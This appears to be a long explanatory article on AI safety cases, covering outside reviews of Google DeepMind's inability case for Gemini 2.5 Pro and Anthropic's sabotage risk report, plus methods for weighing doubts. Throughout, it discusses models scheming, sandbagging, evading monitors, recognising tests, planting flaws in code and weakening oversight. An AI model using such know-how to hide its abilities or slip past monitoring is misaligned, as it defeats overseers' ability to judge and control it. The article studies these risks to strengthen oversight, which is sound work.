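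Google DeepMind listed many defeaters for its own case. A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that reviewers can't follow. It might act faster than its overseers, or have more chances to do harm than any employee. Developers might oversee models less closely than staff because of the volume of code or the cost of oversight. The tests might be too hard or too specific, the human baselines were few and noisy, and poor elicitation or sandbagging might have lowered the scores. Google DeepMind called these defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future.

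### How the reviewers worked

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues were a team of six with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and AI evaluation. Each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the team began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The team used Assurance 2.0 and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

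Each member of the review team first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others. The team then examined the scope of the case, built a model of the system, and worked out how an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm. Two members went through every element of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Others checked the cited literature and weighed the test results. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

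Some of this work filled gaps in the published case. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and in other work had left it to society to set the threshold. The reviewers adopted their own definition: a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The published case also didn't describe the system around the model in use, so the reviewers outlined one with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Google DeepMind's tests covered one of the eleven, the language model itself.

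Many of the doubts in the final review had already appeared in the first round of reading, and the more experienced members found more of them, so it is hard to tell how much the formal method contributed. The members had also studied the method just before that first reading, and no second team reviewed the same case without it. Its structure did let the reviewers attach each doubt to a particular claim, which gives the developer something specific to answer.

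### What they added to the developer's list

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, 10 of them new. They credit Google DeepMind with having already named the other 10, which is much more candid than most published evaluation reports are.

| New doubt | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| The top claim covers every kind of severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | The top claim |
| Somebody could give the model the information it needs | The need for both abilities |
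| The model could persuade staff to relax oversight, or act openly with their approval | The need for both abilities |
| The software around the model could supply part of either ability | The level of ability needed |
| Powerful accounts or leaked passwords could take the place of awareness | The need for awareness |
| The cited experts do not agree on how much awareness is needed | The need for awareness |
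| Nobody has shown that the assumed oversight works | The need for stealth |
| The tests mainly examined the model without the system around it | The stealth tests |
| The pass mark was arbitrary and may be too low | The awareness tests |
| The tests were narrow and limited to single sessions | The awareness tests |

Google DeepMind had doubted whether harm requires top-level stealth and whether its own tests worked. None of the 10 doubts credited to it concerns whether harm requires situational awareness, or whether it requires stealth and situational awareness together. Four of the reviewers' 10 new doubts concern those two questions, which the developer had largely taken for granted, and this is the review's best evidence that outside reviewers are useful.

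The list marks none of the 20 defeaters as eliminated, so an eliminative argument would score 0|20. That makes the case look worse than it is, because several entries overlap. For example, the doubt about elicitation and sandbagging appears once for each set of tests.

The reviewers also objected to the word "or" in the second branch, and recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. The logic of the "or" is fine, because if harm requires both abilities, showing that the model lacks one is enough. Their objection is really to the first branch, because if a model with either ability alone could cause severe harm, the developer would have to rule out both.

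The "or" is supposed to give the argument a backup, since the conclusion still holds if the model turns out to have one of the abilities. But the backup helps much less if a single cause could make both sets of tests unreliable, and Google DeepMind itself named sandbagging as a doubt about both.

### Accidents as counterexamples

The most concrete objection is to the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Google DeepMind's diagram lists threat modelling and examples as evidence for it. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with the oversight of employees, so they looked for counterexamples.

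In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. At both companies, people had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed, so the damage didn't require exceptional stealth.

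Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. Both incidents were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was arguing about deliberate and covert harm. A defender of Google DeepMind's argument could say that a saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, has to hide an intention.

That defence is not very strong, because a saboteur who wrote the same faulty update would have faced the same checks, and those checks let it through. The saboteur would need to make the fault look like a mistake, but that takes far less skill than deceiving close observers for months. The example therefore casts real doubt on the need for *top* human-level stealth, though it doesn't show that no stealth is needed.

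The evidence on situational awareness was also weaker than its label of "expert consensus" suggested. The reviewers read the two sources that Google DeepMind cited to show that awareness is needed. One describes how a model with misaligned aims might deceive its trainers, which supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness but doesn't specify how much. Google DeepMind had not mentioned that the other source also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers reward it.

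### What the tests supported

For each claim about the tests, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered on a five-point scale: strong, moderate, weak, mixed or neutral, and disconfirming.

| Claim | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderately |
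| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderately |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weakly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderately |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient awareness | Weakly |

The argument has weaker support where it moves from test results to conclusions about the real world. The model failed the test, and its failures are informative, but other explanations could account for them nearly as well as a lack of the dangerous ability.

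Only two of the five stealth tests gave Google DeepMind's claim meaningful support. One had the model hide evidence of what it had done over several steps, and the other had it evade a monitor. A third test required long-term strategy, so a model could fail it through bad planning rather than a lack of stealth. The reviewers considered the remaining two weak evidence against the claim. Models often succeeded at one of these, which tested steering decisions, but the reviewers thought it seemed to measure persuasion more than stealth.

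Nine of the eleven awareness tests followed the same pattern, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a setting. The reviewers estimated that the eleven tests amounted to about three distinct ones. A model might fail all nine of the similar tests because it gives up early or handles its tools badly, even if it knows a good deal about its situation. Nearly all the tests also ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks through saved notes and retrieved documents.

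Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers put numbers on such judgements, with measures such as the likelihood ratio. The team decided not to publish any numbers because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two members who did the weighing valued the discipline it imposed but found that its outputs "were not directly useful".

### How strong are the counter-cases?

The first counter-case consists of six arguments against the use of evaluations. The reviewers hold that any one of these arguments, if strong enough, would undermine Google DeepMind's claim. The arguments vary greatly in quality.

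The best of these defeaters concerns coverage. A developer can count how many distinct abilities its tests measure and add tests for the missing ones, such as awareness that grows over several sessions. The main point about sandbagging is also sound, because Google DeepMind named the problem but applied no method to reduce it. However, the review also lists "absence of a proof for lack of sandbagging" among the gaps, and nobody can currently supply such a proof for a frontier model. It would be reasonable to ask a developer to fine-tune the model on demonstrations and to say how far its conclusion depends on the model having tried.

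Another of the six arguments is too general to help judge this case. The reviewers point out that systems able to cause severe harm usually have to meet failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this through black-box testing alone. By the approximation 3/*n*, it would take about three billion runs without a failure. The argument is correct, but it would defeat every behavioural evaluation of every model, however well designed. It is a reason to want other kinds of evidence as well, but it doesn't show a fault in Google DeepMind's tests.

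The second counter-case, about human oversight, exposes the most serious weakness. Google DeepMind's argument depends on oversight of the model being at least as effective as oversight of employees. But the paper doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they could stop it, or what the model can access. It is also unclear whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. People checking the model's work also get tired, trust a tool that has usually been right, and can't read everything it writes. If the model helps write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the model.

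The third counter-case is that testing the product is never enough without assurance about the organisation that makes it. That assurance would cover who controls updates to the model, who checks the evaluation software, and who can stop a release. It is fair to ask a company about these things, but a research paper about sixteen tests could hardly have included the answers.

### What can be said for Google DeepMind

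How much of this criticism is fair depends on the case's purpose. Google DeepMind cited the case in the public documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stated that an experimental version had not reached the company's alert threshold. That suggests the case played some part in a decision. But in its safety framework, the company describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and its thresholds as illustrative. The reviewers found the documents ambiguous and chose to judge the case by the standard for a deployment decision.

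If the paper was research, its lack of a hazard log, a risk target or a detailed description of the system is not a serious failing, because research papers aren't expected to include them. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a fault specific to Google DeepMind. They also praise the case for its unusual clarity and Google DeepMind for releasing the tests. Without that openness they would have had nothing to review, and a company that kept its reasoning vague would not have received a list of 20 defeaters.

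The doubts about the argument itself remain whatever its purpose, because eleven tests that amount to three are weak evidence even in a research paper, and so is an unsupported claim about oversight. Google DeepMind could answer some of the objections by narrowing the top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", to match the body of the paper, which argues only about scheming in an internal deployment. The reviewers took the broad wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind.

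The review did not include running the tests or reading transcripts, although Google DeepMind had made the tests public. The reviewers could therefore find faults in the reasoning but not a broken tool or a scoring error. They recommend that developers let future reviewers run evaluations independently and inspect logs.

### The same case in a robotics firm

Four months later, Barrett and Bloomfield returned to the case with a different team in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They mainly wanted to find a way to check that decision-makers understand the safety cases they rely on. As a trial, they invented a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for workplaces shared with people. Its chief executive wants engineers to write the robots' software with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

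Engineers often build a safety case for a whole product out of cases that suppliers provide for the components. The team first tried to use Google DeepMind's case this way, but the attempt failed for three reasons. The case still had unresolved defeaters. Its $1 billion threshold for harm was far too high for RobotCorp, which could not accept a loss of more than $10 million or a single death. It also relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model.

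That last problem led Barrett and colleagues to conclude that Google DeepMind's supposed inability case was arguably a control case. It showed only that the model could not do harm while Google was watching, not that it was incapable of harm. The reviewers had noted the same confusion in their first round but had not pursued it then.

The team then added two lines of defence to the argument, while keeping the claim that the model lacks the ability to scheme. One is a set of physical limits on the robots that no software can override. The other is a set of checks on the agent's code, including automated tools that the agent can't modify, two human reviewers for safety-relevant changes, and a procedure for withdrawing everything the agent has written if it is caught scheming.

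The team listed 18 defeaters, 11 of which concerned the inability argument. It noted that many of these would have defeated an argument based on inability alone, but mattered less once the case relied mainly on safeguards. For instance, a robot arm with a mechanical limit on its force can't exceed that limit even if the model hid its abilities in tests. The team planned to drop the inability argument in the next version.

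But the safeguards also raise doubts. RobotCorp's target is a probability below 1 in 40,000 that scheming through product code causes unacceptable harm within three months. Without the inability argument, two lines of defence remain. If an attempt at sabotage were certain and the two failed independently, each could fail about one time in 200 before the risk reached that limit, because 200 × 200 = 40,000. But if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of something that defeats both, such as a change to the specification that the robots' limits and the code checks both rely on, the total risk is at least 1 in 1,000, or 40 times the target. A related doubt is that the separate properties of the code checks might share a way of failing. The team rated this doubt high in severity and left it open.

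The code checks also still rely on an assumption about the model's ability. RobotCorp would test them by planting harmful changes and counting how many get caught, assuming that the adversary writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. The study treats the concern that a model might recognise tests as irrelevant to the safeguards. That seems too generous, because a model that recognised tests might hide its skill and then write better sabotage than any of the planted changes. RobotCorp would need either a safety margin or some evidence of the upper limit of the model's ability.

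No one had tested the safeguards either. The study marks the evidence for all the code checks "to be gathered", and RobotCorp is fictional. The team responded by changing the chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the safeguards. That decision needs much less confidence. This is a practical way to use a list of open defeaters, because the list also shows which work to fund.

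The team also compared its case with British government guidance on malicious employees and found routes to harm that it had missed, none of which requires the agent to sabotage code. The agent might influence employees, teach them harmful skills, or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In March 2026, METR published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6. It had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It considered eight routes, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Its argument combined evidence about the model's aims, limits on its abilities, and security and monitoring, so it did not depend solely on any one claim that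 the model was unable to do something.

METR had much better access than Google DeepMind's reviewers. It read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and asked more than two dozen questions. Its method was similar to eliminative argumentation, though it did not use eliminative argumentation itself. It rated each major claim and recorded each doubt as minor, significant or critical. A critical issue was one that would have made METR significantly disagree with the conclusion.

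METR found no critical issues and agreed with the overall conclusion. One of its two major objections was that Anthropic might have missed problems when it assessed Opus 4.6's aims, because the model may recognise artificial tests and METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. METR was therefore uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

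The other objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of them had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them. In a later review of another Anthropic risk report, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

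Sixteen opinions are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and the revised answers weaken that evidence further. METR believes evaluators can still build tests that establish an upper limit on current models' capabilities, so Anthropic had a better option than asking its staff.

Private access helped METR remove some doubts. It had questioned the evidence that Anthropic's training did not reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic gave more detail about an automated scan of its training tasks, and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. That raised a new doubt, which Anthropic reduced by having people check the unscanned tasks. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Goodenough and colleagues followed the same process with the keypad, answering one doubt and then examining the next.

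Through its access, METR also learned of a problem that readers could not have found from the public report. Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

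After reading METR's first draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. A reviewer can drop an issue because the developer supplied evidence or because the developer reworded the disputed passage, and METR mostly doesn't say which happened in its list of removed issues. METR recommends that people instead read its review of the original version, which keeps all the objections.

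METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence that the model is not causing frequent trouble, but it is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. The people responsible for the Nimrod had thirty years of flights to reassure them before the fatal accident. Nobody deciding whether to release Opus 4.6 could have used the record either, since it came from public use after the release.

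Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. It didn't use the veto, and its check before publication led to only one change: METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. But a developer with a veto can allow favourable reviews and block the rest, so the absence of a damning review is weak evidence that none was written. METR had permission to say publicly that a review was under way, which offers some protection because people would notice if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to removing sensitive details.

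## How should remaining doubts be weighed, and when can the search stop?

METR graded each of its doubts about Anthropic's argument as minor, significant or critical. A Baconian count gives every doubt equal weight, so a crashed server counts the same as a misprint. A developer with three open doubts out of eight still has to work out how serious the three are, which to tackle first, and when to stop looking for more.

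### Why counting doubts misleads

Graydon's NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) traces the problem to a change in the meaning of the notation. L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised it, used i|n as a rank. He illustrated his method with the biologist Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch tested whether bees returned to food on a blue card, and also varied the shape and smell of the food source in case the bees were using those instead. Cohen's method orders such variables, starting with the one most likely to prove the hypothesis false. Each test varies everything the previous tests varied, plus one more variable. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has also passed the first three, so rank 4 always means more support than rank 3, though not by any fixed amount.

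Goodenough and colleagues kept the notation but dropped the ordering, so a count of three eliminated doubts can refer to any three. Graydon shows the consequence with two doubts about a software test. One is that engineers tested the wrong version, and the other is that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Eliminating either doubt gives 1|2, but an engineer who has ruled out only the memory errors has learned almost nothing.

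An analyst can also change the score by splitting or merging doubts. Graydon cites Goodenough and colleagues' own example, in which the same gap in test coverage scores 1|2 or 3|4 depending on whether the analyst counts program paths or blocks of code. A cyber evaluator could list "the test environment was faulty" as one doubt, or list the server, the network, the tools and the clock separately. If all four worked, listing them separately gives a better score from the same evidence.

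In a proposal that Graydon reviews, Duan and colleagues turn the count into a probability curve whose width represents uncertainty. Splitting every doubt in two changes 4|6 to 8|12 and, by their formula, reduces the width from 0.50 to 0.31, even though nobody has learned anything new.

Overlapping doubts distort the count too. In the list of 20 doubts about Google DeepMind's case, a single piece of work might remove two entries. Honest searching can also lower a developer's score. A developer at 5|6 who looks harder and finds two more real doubts drops to 5|8, while a competitor who stopped looking stays at 5|6.

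Goodenough and colleagues reply that a sensible developer would leave trivial doubts off the list, just as it would leave absurd hazards out of a safety case. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. Goodenough and colleagues also reply that readers should look at the residual doubts and ignore the ratio, since 1|2 and 3|4 both leave one doubt to deal with. This second reply is better, but it works only if readers examine the doubts rather than count them. The number of residual doubts is as arbitrary as the total, because an analyst can split "elicitation was weak" into separate doubts about prompts, scaffold, budget and fine-tuning.

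Graydon allows that the count could still be useful if most doubts are similar enough in weight, but in 2016 he knew of no study that had tested whether they are. He recommended giving the count a different name from Cohen's rank and warning readers that nobody had validated it.

### Multiplying confidence, or adding up doubt

Assurance 2.0 can instead attach probabilities to an argument, an approach with a poor record. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. By altering the inventors' own examples, they got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were trying to check an argument's logic and measure confidence in it at the same time, so they check the logic first and calculate probabilities only for arguments that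 pass.

Somebody then estimates the probability of each claim at the bottom of the argument, given its evidence, and of each side-claim. Two rules carry these estimates upwards. If claim C depends on sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W, the product rule is

*P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)*

The sum of doubts is more cautious. The doubt about a claim is one minus its probability, and the rule subtracts all the doubts from one:

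*P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S₁)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ))]*

Barrett and colleagues' 2025 study of confidence applies both rules to the part of the cyber template that deals with novel attacks. The developer claims it could detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within a day, staff to update the safety case within five days, and the company to shut the model down within another day. If these steps have illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and the side-claim is certain, the product is 0.43. The doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7, so the second rule gives a lower bound of 0.30. The study also allows for doubt about the side-claims, which lowers the product to about 0.17. The doubts then add up to more than one, so the second rule's lower bound is zero.

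The product rule assumes that the parts fail independently, or that each estimate was made assuming the other parts are true. The sum of doubts doesn't need independence, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the parts are related. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly state that the sum needs independence as well.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that any good estimate will lie between the two results, but that isn't guaranteed either. If one overworked team handles monitoring, updating and shutdown, the three steps may tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the whole claim would be as likely as its least likely part, 0.6, which is well above the product. Dependence between steps that must all succeed can therefore make the whole claim more likely than the product, even though dependence between tests of one claim weakens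 the evidence, as it did with sandbagging.

The fragment has seven components, counting side-claims. Barrett and colleagues calculate that each would need about 99.3% confidence, under either rule, for the whole to reach 95%. In an argument with 50 components, each would need about 99.9%. Few of the inferences examined so far could support such high confidence, least of all those about elicitation. The requirement is lower if a claim has two independent lines of support and needs only one of them to hold.

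Both rules also give more thorough arguments lower confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that cutting any part of an argument raises the calculated confidence in its conclusion. They answer that the logic check should catch the cut, because the remaining claims would no longer establish the conclusion. They consider the absolute confidence values almost meaningless and use them to compare one version of an argument with another. In a note added in August 2025, they no longer recommend either rule for general use and refer readers to newer methods that take account of why the sub-claims support the main claim.

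### Asking fifty simulated experts

The rules need starting probabilities, and human experts often disagree about them. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates repeatable with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist, policy analyst and futurist. They answered for up to five rounds, stopping sooner if their estimates were close together.

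The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's users, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. They then asked it how likely each of the cyber template's eight defeaters was to be sustained (turn out to be true).

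The panel put seven of the eight defeaters between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, the possibility that a scheming model gets past fine-tuning, at 19%. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points.

That is good evidence that the method is repeatable, but not that the numbers are right. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people. The weighting is also odd, because copies that changed their estimates least between rounds counted most, even though the rounds are meant to let experts change their minds.

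The forecasting trial is also a weak guide to this task. A Metaculus question has a definite answer by a known date, whereas the defeaters were statements such as "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed". That is almost certainly true of some attacks, but it doesn't specify how many would matter. The template describes a hypothetical model, so the panel had no test results to consider. The panel's knowledge ended in October 2023, before researchers published most of the sandbagging experiments described earlier, which makes its 19% for scheming particularly hard to rely on.

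If the figures are taken literally and the eight defeaters are independent, the chance that all of them are false is about 1 in 3,700, which would defeat the template. Barrett and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because they expect further work on a real case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters. The figures range only from 62% to 73%, so they give little help in choosing where to start that work. A panel of people who know the case would be more useful, with language models suggesting arguments the panel may have missed. Barrett and colleagues also think that mixing humans and models would improve the method.

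### One result, scored both ways

Suppose a model fails 300 attempts to break into simulated company networks, each with a different design. The developer claims that the model would succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts on real small companies. The table lists eight doubts about this claim and gives an invented probability that each is well founded, given the work done so far.

| Doubt | Evidence so far | Eliminated? | Probability |
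|---|---|---|---|
| The server or tools were broken | A program with the known solution succeeded on every network | Yes | 1% |
| The scorer missed successes | Two people read a sample of failed runs | Yes | 1% |
| The model was unlucky | 300 failures on 300 different networks | Yes | 2% |
| The model refused to try | The team tested a version without refusal training | Yes | 1% |
| The token budget was too small | The score stayed at zero when the team doubled the budget | Yes | 5% |
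| A better scaffold would succeed | The team used only one scaffold | No | 25% |
| The model held back on purpose | A monitor found nothing in its reasoning | No | 5% |
| Real networks are easier to break into | Nobody has compared them | No | 20% |

The Baconian count is 5|8. In the probability calculations, each sub-claim is that one of the doubts is unfounded, and the side-claim is that the list of doubts is complete. If the developer treats the side-claim as certain, the overall claim has a probability of 0.51 under the product rule and at least 0.40 under the sum of doubts.

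The two systems diverge when something changes:

| Change | Count | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5\|8 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations cuts the doubt about holding back to 1% | 6\|8 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Two new scaffolds also fail, which cuts that doubt to 5% | 6\|8 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| An analyst splits the first doubt into three, all eliminated | 7\|10 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
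| A reviewer finds a new doubt, rated at 10% | 5\|9 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| The developer deletes the doubt about real networks | 5\|7 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Resolving the doubt about fine-tuning improves the count as much as resolving the doubt about new scaffolds, but resolving the one about scaffolds raises the product about six times as much. Splitting a doubt improves the count but not the product. The product handles both cases better, but it depends heavily on guessed probabilities. It would be 0.34 if the doubt about scaffolds were 50% instead of 25%, and 0.62 if that doubt were 10%.

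The last two rows show that both systems penalize the developer for finding a doubt and reward the developer for deleting one. In the probabilistic version, this happens because the list is assumed to be complete. If the developer had given that side-claim a probability of 0.85, the product would have started at 0.44. The reviewer's new doubt would then have accounted for part of the allowance for unlisted problems. The developer might have raised the side-claim to 0.94 in response, which would have left the product at 0.44. The count has no equivalent allowance.

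Both 0.51 and 0.44 are probabilities that the argument holds, not that the model is unable to break in. If a better scaffold exists, the argument fails, but the model's success rate with that scaffold might still be under 1%. Under the strict rules of Assurance 2.0, the developer could not rely on either number yet, because three open defeaters leave the claim unsupported.

### Does removing a doubt raise confidence or restore it?

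In eliminative argumentation, confidence grows with every doubt removed, whereas in Assurance 2.0 refuting a defeater leaves the argument unchanged. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater raises confidence, although their method for ranking defeaters assumes that it does.

Much of the disagreement is about which starting level of confidence to measure from. Suppose evaluators are 80% confident in a claim and have never thought about the token budget. A reviewer raises a doubt about it, which they judge 10% likely to be right, and their confidence falls to 72%. They then find that a larger budget makes no difference, which restores their confidence to 80%. A second team with the same evidence allowed for the budget from the beginning and so started at 72%. The same experiment raises its confidence to 80%. Both teams end at 80%, but the first was overconfident before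 the reviewer raised the doubt.

On this view, eliminating a doubt adds confidence roughly in proportion to how serious the doubt was. In a report, ruling out random memory errors adds no measurable confidence, while ruling out the possibility that a better scaffold would change the result adds a lot. A long list of eliminated doubts should therefore add little confidence if the doubts were trivial.

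The search can also change confidence in the parts of the case that nobody has examined. If capable reviewers spend a month on an argument and every doubt they raise proves unfounded, other doubts are less likely to be justified too. Finding a real fault lowers confidence in the unexamined parts, even if the fault can be fixed. Evaluators who find a broken tool can remove that doubt completely by repairing the tool and rerunning the test, but they now have reason to check their other tools. METR reacted this way when Anthropic disclosed problems in one of its experiments.

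### When to stop looking

Goodenough and colleagues, as quoted by Graydon, stop where a new doubt "seems unproductive", as they did with the keypad. The analyst marks that point as "assumed OK", and a reviewer may challenge the mark. The weakness is that a developer close to a launch date will judge further doubts unproductive too early.

In Assurance 2.0, the search can stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, a condition Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility. This is more demanding, but it allows the search to end with some questions unanswered. If a developer will release its model only with strong filters on cyber requests, and has good evidence that the filters work, the doubt about scaffolds may no longer affect the decision. The rule is useless if the developer has decided to release the model regardless, since no doubt could then change the decision.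 The developer therefore needs to write down beforehand which findings would stop or restrict the release.

The overlap between reviewers' lists gives some evidence of how many doubts remain unfound. Suppose two reviewers work separately, one finding 12 doubts and the other 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first's 12, or two-thirds, so 10 is probably about two-thirds of the total. That suggests about 15 doubts, of which the two have found 14. If they had only 4 in common, the same reasoning would suggest 30 doubts with 12 still missing, and stopping would be premature. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. For doubts, the estimate is usually too low because both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones. It also depends on how they split doubts into separate items. Google DeepMind's reviewers first wrote down their doubts alone, so a team that works like theirs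 already has the data for this check.

Aviation offers another way to limit the search. Testing alone can't establish the one-in-a-billion failure rate that critical aircraft systems must meet, so regulators narrow the task in two ways (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). They begin with justified confidence in how engineers built the software, which makes each failure-free hour stronger evidence. When service begins, they also need assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, and experience from those flights then supports a wider claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that this approach might reduce the testing needed from about a billion hours to about 10,000.

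A developer could release a model to a few vetted customers and keep searching for defeaters while they use it. This requires a much weaker safety claim than a public release does, but it works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. A few months without incident among vetted customers are also weak evidence about what criminals would do with the model.

### Which doubt to tackle first

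Barrett and colleagues propose an order of work. Doubts about the argument's logic come first, because an error there can make the rest of the work irrelevant. Next come doubts that would force large changes to the system or the argument if they proved right. The developer ranks the others by a score:

*score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)*

Probability is the chance that the defeater is right, impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the main claim, and effort is a judgement from 0 to 1. A team sets the weights according to how much it thinks each factor matters.

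They apply the score to two defeaters in the fragment about novel attacks. The first, that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. The second, that commercial pressure might keep a dangerous model online, has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8. With all weights set to one, the first scores 1.38 and the second 0.85, so the team would investigate monitoring first.

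Adding probability and impact is a mistake when one is much larger than the other. If refuting the first defeater had no impact, it would still score 1.25 and come first. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. A simpler fix is to multiply probability by impact, as risk assessments usually do. The scores become 0.10 and 0.024, which leaves the order unchanged, and any defeater with no impact scores zero.

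It makes sense to examine probable defeaters first, because a team that finds a fatal problem early avoids the remaining work and, if the model is already in use, shortens people's exposure to the danger. A developer that wanted only a higher confidence figure would instead begin with doubts it expected to refute. In the invented cyber test, the doubt about scaffolds should come first on either approach, because it is the most probable, removing it adds the most confidence, and trying two more scaffolds takes much less work than studying hundreds of real networks.

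### Accepting what is left

Some doubts will remain when the work stops, and Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to accept each one in writing as a tolerable risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to survive two faults, with good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission. More than two faults could still occur, so somebody must decide whether that risk is tolerable.

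How much a remaining doubt matters depends on both its probability and the harm that could result. A 5% chance that a model held back in a test might be acceptable if the worst result is a few more break-ins at small companies, but it would be very hard to accept for a claim about help with a biological weapon. Small doubts can also add up. If every test used the same slightly unclear instructions, each result might be good enough on its own even though the whole set is unreliable.

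Barrett and colleagues find that this step can become circular. The cyber template relies on monitoring after release to catch novel attacks. The monitoring might miss one, and assessing that residual doubt means estimating the likelihood and damage of an attack that nobody has yet imagined. They suggest arguing instead that society could withstand and recover from such attacks, though that would be a different and larger safety case.

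The person who accepts the risk is usually an executive without a technical background. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a sentencing statement, in which the evaluator gives a decision and the reasons for it. In Barrett and colleagues' version, evaluators also declare that they actively looked for doubts and identified what evidence would disprove the claim. Barrett and colleagues also advise stating the chance that something goes wrong, because people take more risks when they hear the chance that it goes right. An executive deciding about the invented model should therefore read that there is about a one-in-four chance that a better scaffold would break the argument, since the count 5|8 would be much easier to accept without question.

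### Keeping a record

An accepted doubt can disappear from later documents, as Anthropic's warning about its LAB-Bench biology test did. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording each defeater. They surveyed 46 papers on safety cases and related documentation, derived 16 criteria for a good record, and arranged them under six questions. For the doubt about scaffolds, a shortened card might read:

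| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open |
| What? | The inability claim depends on one scaffold, and another might let the model succeed |
| Why? | New scaffolds have greatly improved other models' scores, and one success in a hundred would defeat the claim |
| Who? | An outside reviewer with experience of breaking into networks for clients |
| When? | Found before release; reopen when a substantially different scaffold appears |
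| Where? | The inference from true performance to best performance, in the cyber tests only |
| How? | Try two more scaffolds; if both fail, attackers may still have a better one |

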